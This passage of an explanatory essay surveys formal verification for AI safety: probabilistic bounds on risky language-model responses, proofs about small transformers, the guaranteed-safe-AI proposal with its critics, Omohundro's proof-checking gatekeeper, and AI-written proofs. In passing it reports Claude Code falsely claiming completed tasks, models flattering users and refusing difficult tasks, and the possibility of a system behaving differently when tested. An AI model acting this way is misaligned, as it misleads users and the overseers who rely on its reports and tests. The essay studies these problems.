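One approach deals with a single prompt at a time. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The probability of a complete response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) uses this to put guaranteed limits on how likely a model is to give an acceptable response. The program explores possible responses as a branching tree, always extending the most probable unfinished one, and runs an automatic checker on each finished response. Suppose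 the responses that have passed the check so far have a total probability of 0.55, and those that have failed have a total of 0.15. The remaining 0.30 belongs to responses that haven't been checked, so the chance of an acceptable response is between 0.55 and 0.85. Further exploration narrows the range.

They called a prompt risky if the chance of an acceptable response was below 90%, so the prompt in this example would already count as risky. They tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, on prompts designed to provoke bad responses. For the largest, Llama-3.3-70B, the program proved that 279 of 300 prompts inviting toxic language were risky and that one was safe. On prompts about insecure code, it left between 120 and 161 of the 300 undecided, depending on the model.

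These are real guarantees, and random sampling produced far fewer of them with the same amount of computation. But each one applies to only one prompt, one model and one way of choosing tokens. Wadhwa and colleagues also capped responses at 16 or 32 tokens, roughly a sentence or two, and the number of branches grows rapidly with length. Even with this cap, each prompt took about two minutes.

The guarantees also depend on the checker. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledged that harmfulness has "no complete formal specification", so they used another trained classifier to judge toxicity. If that classifier misses an insult, the program counts the insult as acceptable. They also tested whether a model's written reasoning is a good guide to its answer. In two reasoning models, 22% and 49% of the reasoning chains with acceptable draft code led to a provably risky final answer.

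A more ambitious goal is to prove something about a model's performance on all inputs. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues attempted this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) for very small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They trained 151 of them to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. This task has an obvious specification and only about 16.8 million possible inputs, so a computer can try them all. Trying them all proved an average accuracy of 99.92%, but took around 140 trillion operations.

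Gross and colleagues looked for shorter proofs by working out how the networks solved the task. Each network had learned to pay much more attention to larger numbers and to copy the number that received the most. A proof that used part of this explanation needed only about 34 million operations and guaranteed 95.3% accuracy. A proof that used more of it needed about 2 million but guaranteed only 70.2%, although the networks' actual accuracy was unchanged.

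The guarantee weakened because the explanation was incomplete. Some of what the weights did looked like noise. Nobody knew how the noise in different parts of the network would combine, so the proofs had to assume the worst combination. The errors from this assumption compound from one part of a network to the next. Gross and colleagues saw this as a key challenge even for networks with a single layer. Language models have many layers and no specification as simple as "pick the largest number". The result is evidence that understanding a network can shorten a proof, but it gives little reason to expect a useful proof about a large model soon.

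### Reliability without proof

For now, people have to judge language models mainly by testing them. In November 2025, Murray wrote that getting systems such as ChatGPT or Claude Code to work reliably "remains a major challenge", because they tend to flatter users, refuse difficult tasks and make things up. Murray was commenting on the hacking campaign that Anthropic had described, in which Claude Code often falsely reported that it had completed tasks. Murray suggested this might explain why the attackers succeeded against only a few of about 30 targets, and also noted that people can bypass the guardrails meant to stop these systems from causing harm.

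Evidence from a year later supports the point about reliability. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and closely related versions of a question.

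Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so models probably fail less often on easy questions in general. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and more time to reason helped the models much less with visual perception than with text.

That test used only single exchanges, and longer conversations bring further problems. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots become dramatically less reliable in longer conversations*, Laban and colleagues found that models do worse when users reveal a task over several messages. The models often settled on an answer before they had all the details, then relied too heavily on their earlier responses, including wrong ones. Reducing the randomness of the models' output did not fix this.

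## What does this mean for proposals to make AI provably safe?

"Provably safe AI" can refer to several aims. Some researchers want to prove that an AI system will behave safely in the world. Others want to prove properties of the ordinary software around a model, such as the operating system that confines it or the servers that store its weights. A third group wants AI to write ordinary software and prove it correct.

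Murray has done some work towards each aim. The verified certifier and the floating-point paper concern a model's own behaviour, but only how it responds to small changes in a picture. The seL4 proofs concern software that could surround a model. Murray also used AI tools to develop the floating-point proofs. None of this work addresses "guaranteed safe AI", the best-known plan for proving that AI systems behave safely, so any comparison with that plan is an inference.

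Proofs about the software surrounding an AI model are the closest to what already exists. Suppose a hospital runs a language model in one seL4 partition and keeps patient records in another, with no channel between them. Under its assumptions, the seL4 theorem shows that the records cannot reach the model's software through the kernel. It does not rule out the model giving doctors bad advice over a permitted channel, because the theorem does not depend on what messages mean.

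RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a whole data centre along these lines, to protect models' weights and users' data. The design partitions the system, uses hardware that lets data flow in only one direction, and relies on formally verified protocols for communication between zones. RAND thinks engineers could build one with existing technology. However, it would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, which are similar to the restrictions that made the seL4 proof possible. Because of these limits, RAND recommends it mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

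### Guaranteed safe AI

A proof that an AI system is safe has to cover what happens after its output leaves the computer. A robustness certificate relates a network's inputs to its outputs, but whether an output harms anyone depends on the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, therefore proposed combining three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. It has to represent both risks with known probabilities and uncertainty about what the probabilities are.
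- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, which other people can audit, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

The strongest guarantee would be that the system meets the specification for every input. A weaker one would limit the probability of a violation. If *S* is the specification and *δ* the highest acceptable risk, it might read:

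*For every world model under consideration, the probability in that model that the system violates S is at most δ.*

The 17 authors wanted society to set the acceptable level of risk, ideally by collective deliberation. The world model would have to cover every future effect relevant to the specification. When it simplifies, it would have to overstate the range of possible effects where feasible. If nobody could find a proof or formally define the harm, they would accept an estimated limit on the risk, provided the estimate converges as the computer does more work.

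Some proponents of provably safe AI have argued that testing alone can't justify high confidence in powerful systems. Testers may miss a dangerous input that an attacker later finds, and a system might detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Test results may also stop applying when conditions change. If a self-driving car covers a million miles safely, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, but that estimate holds only while road conditions stay the same. Human drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they get used to them.

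Dalrymple and colleagues pointed to bridges as a precedent. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but a deeper theory of engineering later reduced the rate to under 0.4% per decade. They acknowledged that "harm" and "causation" are hard to define formally, and suggested using several specifications at once or learning specifications from data.

### Two critics

Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), replied that models of bridges produce estimates, and that no engineered system in the physical world comes with a proof of how it will behave. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. This guaranteed that the software would not fail because of bugs in its code, but it did not guarantee a successful landing or rule out a defective transistor. About half of all Mars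 missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of it.

Dickson's main example was the DNA synthesizer, a machine that makes DNA to order. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, two of the 17 authors, had suggested in an earlier paper that such machines could come with safety proofs. Dickson argued that predicting exactly how a new virus affects people would require simulating a human body for years. The body has an estimated 36 trillion cells, and in 2022 a leading research team simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately simple cell. Scientists would also need detailed measurements of a body before they could start the simulation, and they had mapped only about a millionth of one human brain.

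Dickson expected AI to help with proving theorems, but saw little sign that it would help with modelling or specification. An AI at the level of a human expert would add to the millions of hours that experts have already spent on these problems. If solving them takes a far more capable AI, the solution will arrive after the dangers it was meant to prevent. Even a correct proof would not show that the physical machine matches the one in the proof. Buyers would need continual inspections, and someone using a chatbot over the internet could not inspect the machine running it.

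Zac Hatfield-Dodds also objected to the world model. Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a popular tool for property-based testing, which checks a stated property of a program on many automatically generated inputs. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), Hatfield-Dodds said that the approach of Dalrymple and colleagues does not solve the safety problem ("you've just moved it around a bit"), because its supporters still have to convince people that the world model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather they spent the time working out directly what could go wrong, and said that proving DNA is safe for humans would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

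Hatfield-Dodds thought that even a small language model has far too many weights for verification tools, and that any proof that treats floating-point numbers as real numbers is "completely irrelevant". Murray's 2026 paper only partly supports this, because a proof about real numbers remained useful in 32-bit arithmetic once it allowed for rounding. But it was not useful in 16-bit arithmetic, and companies commonly run large models at that precision or lower.

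Some people propose building verified software tools instead of generally capable AI. Hatfield-Dodds liked the idea of AI writing verified software but doubted it could replace work on AI safety. Explicitly programmed software will not match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so people will keep using learned models. A tool also becomes an agent if someone repeatedly asks it for the best next action and has a robot carry out each answer.

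### Omohundro's replies

Omohundro agreed with Hatfield-Dodds that proofs about the weights of large language models are unlikely to be practical. The plan was instead to place a "gatekeeper" between the model and anything it can affect. The model may compute in any way, but it must supply a proof that each action it proposes meets the specification. The gatekeeper checks the proof, which is much easier than finding it, and blocks the action if the check fails, so nobody has to trust the model or understand how it works.

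Under Omohundro's proposal for the DNA synthesizer, a biosafety board might draw up a list of approved sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine cannot make anything else. He never intended a program to work out which sequences are harmful. More generally, he wanted engineers to design systems to be verifiable, instead of trying to verify existing ones. Chip designers, for example, follow rules that let them predict a chip's behaviour without simulating every atom.

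Omohundro argued that safety proofs are urgent because powerful AI will find and exploit every weakness, so a complex system without such a proof will very probably be unsafe. Verified hardware could limit how much computing power an AI can use, which would help stop people from turning tools into uncontrolled agents. Omohundro conceded that this is harder if dangerous models can run on a phone.

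The approved list makes the proof much more realistic, but each component can still be wrong:

| Component | If the proof must show that the DNA is harmless | If the proof must show only that the DNA is on the approved list |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Has to predict effects on the human body, and may omit biology that nobody yet understands | Has to describe how the machine turns an order into DNA, and may omit a hardware fault |
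| Safety specification | Has to define harm, and may miss an indirect kind | Is the list itself, and the board may have approved something dangerous |
| Verifier | Has to handle a vast model, and a bug could let a false proof through | Has a much simpler job, but a bug could still let a false proof through |

With the list, the proof no longer covers which DNA is dangerous. The board judges that, much as the owner of an seL4 system decides who may send information to whom. This division of labour is sensible where experts can review the permitted actions in advance. It would not work for a chatbot, because nobody can list every harmless answer to every question.

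A participant in the discussion of Dickson's post argued that it is much harder to prove that a program never harms anything else than to prove that it withstands attack. A team might well prove that its program withstands attack, because that requirement concerns only the program itself. But the program might also send a series of normal requests that happens to trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database. To rule out such harm, the team would have to describe every system the program might reach and every way each could fail.

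### Comparison with the limits of security proofs

Dickson's first objection, that proofs cover models and not the world, is close to what Murray and van Oorschot wrote in 2018 about ordinary software. Dickson concluded that we should look elsewhere for protection against the worst AI threats. Murray and van Oorschot drew the milder conclusion that people should state a proof's assumptions clearly, check them in use and find out how much protection remains when one fails.

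The gap between the model and reality is probably much wider for AI. The seL4 proof relies on a model of a processor. Engineers can read the processor's manual and test the processor against the model, but the model still left out the cache. A world model for a general-purpose AI system would have to describe people, who react to the system and may try to defeat it.

Doubt about the world model can easily outweigh the risk calculated in a proof. Suppose a proof puts the chance of a disaster at one in a million, and experts think there is a 1% chance that the world model omits something critical. If nothing is known about the risk in that case, the overall chance of disaster could be as high as about 1%. Reducing the proved figure to one in a billion would hardly change this. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using many world models, which would help if at least one of them is close enough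 to reality.

These proposals would also have the side effects that Murray and van Oorschot warned about. A gatekeeper blocks every action that lacks a valid proof, including useful ones, so a company that installs one may lose customers to a company that doesn't. Hatfield-Dodds made a similar point about verified tools in general.

Dickson calls for continual inspection, much as Murray and van Oorschot want methods for tracking assumptions after deployment. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, also presented a mathematical proof, based on Kurt Gödel's reasoning about incompleteness, to support continuously monitoring and updating the security of AI systems.

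### What verified software would stop

In a June 2026 article on the security of ordinary software, Murray argued that once AI makes flaws easy to find, new software must be "secure by construction", and that defenders should put basic practices first. The first point resembles Omohundro's argument about urgency. If an attacker needs months of skilled work to find a flaw, developers can hope to fix most flaws in time. That becomes less realistic when a machine can search all day, whereas a proof removes a whole class of flaws at once.

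The second half matters because most software has no proof and won't get one soon, and because many break-ins don't depend on faulty code. Runtime Verification's *AI is making software harder to secure* (2026) describes four incidents from about one week. Attackers got into Vercel, a web-hosting company, through an outside AI tool that had too much access. Bitwarden, which makes a password manager, shipped a backdoor from a compromised component. At Lovable, which makes an AI tool for building apps, any user could read any other user's project. KelpDAO, a cryptocurrency project, lost $292 million after someone compromised a single outside verifier, which then signed a forged message.

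Runtime Verification sells verification services, but it concluded that the code in each case did what its developers had written it to do. A proof that the code matched its design would therefore have prevented none of the incidents. Trying to prove a better requirement might have prevented the one at Lovable. If Lovable's developers had specified that users can read only their own projects, any attempt to prove it would have failed and exposed the problem. The more obvious remedies for the other two incidents are to limit what outside tools can access, in Vercel's case, and to avoid relying on a single verifier, in KelpDAO's.

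### When AI writes the proofs

Cost used to be the main obstacle to verification, as the decades of labour behind the seL4 proofs show. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argued that AI would soon make proofs much cheaper, and that language models suit this work because their mistakes do little damage. If a model produces a false step, the proof checker rejects it and the model tries again.

Formal verification has since come to take much less effort. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a verification company, in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports a total of 180 million lines, about 180 times the length of all the seL4 proofs to date. The proofs cover the compiled code, and the project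 also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

The guarantees are narrower than readers might assume from the word "verified". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they apply to 239 entry points that developers already used for automated testing, and to inputs under 64 megabytes on a modelled RISC-V processor running a modelled Linux. Within those limits, the program finishes normally without crashing, misusing memory or failing one of its built-in checks.

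Almost every program should meet that requirement, so nobody had to define what each library is for. An image library that decoded every photograph upside down could still pass. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), published six weeks later, deals with logic bugs like this one, which break the unwritten rules of how a program should work and rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect.

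Mathematics shows how far AI can go when the specification is already settled. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found it with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Nobody has to read all those lines, because people only have to confirm that the formal statement matches the conjecture, whose meaning mathematicians agreed on long ago. A 76,000-line version followed within days and passed the computer checks that Michael Rubinstein described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of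 the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), so the length of an AI-written proof is a poor measure of its difficulty.

Software rarely comes with such a statement. Kleppmann expected the difficulty to move to specifications, where developers must ensure that the properties they prove are the ones they care about. For example, if a specification only requires a sorting program to return a list in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification must also require the output to contain exactly the same items as the input.

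Even experts leave such gaps. Feng and Sergey (2026) tested specifications from leading benchmarks for AI systems that write verified code, and described the results in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications*. About 10% of the specifications were too weak because they accepted programs they should have rejected. People wrote these specifications, according to Sergey's announcement of the results, and the benchmarks are widely cited. Testing can miss gaps, so the true share may be higher.

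Automation can produce specifications too, but not yet reliably. For *FVSpec* (2026), Dougherty, von Hippel and colleagues collected 11,039 property-based tests from real Python projects. In each test, a programmer had already written down something the code should always do. The researchers automatically translated only 2,772 of the tests (25%) into Lean specifications, and they often kept several versions of the same test because none was clearly the best.

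Kleppmann thought AI could help translate between ordinary and formal language, and that the risk of losing subtleties was manageable. Feng and Sergey were more cautious, and did not want to leave specifications to language models without a reliable automatic way to check them. In a keynote at PLDI, a programming-languages conference, Kim (2026) called validation the new bottleneck and suggested both proving a proposed property and testing it on the real system. Testing can show that a property is not worth trying to prove, or that a proved property fails in practice because the model of the system was wrong.

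Making proofs easier to produce also makes Omohundro's gatekeeper more practical, since the plan requires an AI to supply a proof with every action. *Certificates in AI* (Barrett, Henzinger and Seshia, 2026) describes a similar approach, in which AI systems deliver results with certificates that others can check. Barrett and Seshia also co-wrote the 2024 proposal. ARIA, the British research agency where Dalrymple worked when that proposal appeared, now funds both the foundations of AI-assisted formal methods and teams that apply today's tools to practical problems, according to its *Safeguarded AI programme thesis*.

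A gatekeeper enforces only the specification it has. A careful reader can find a gap in a sorting program's specification within a minute and close it with one more line. Kleppmann's claim that writing a specification is far easier than writing a proof is convincing for software like that, but much less so for a requirement such as "never cause harm", which nobody has managed to state formally.
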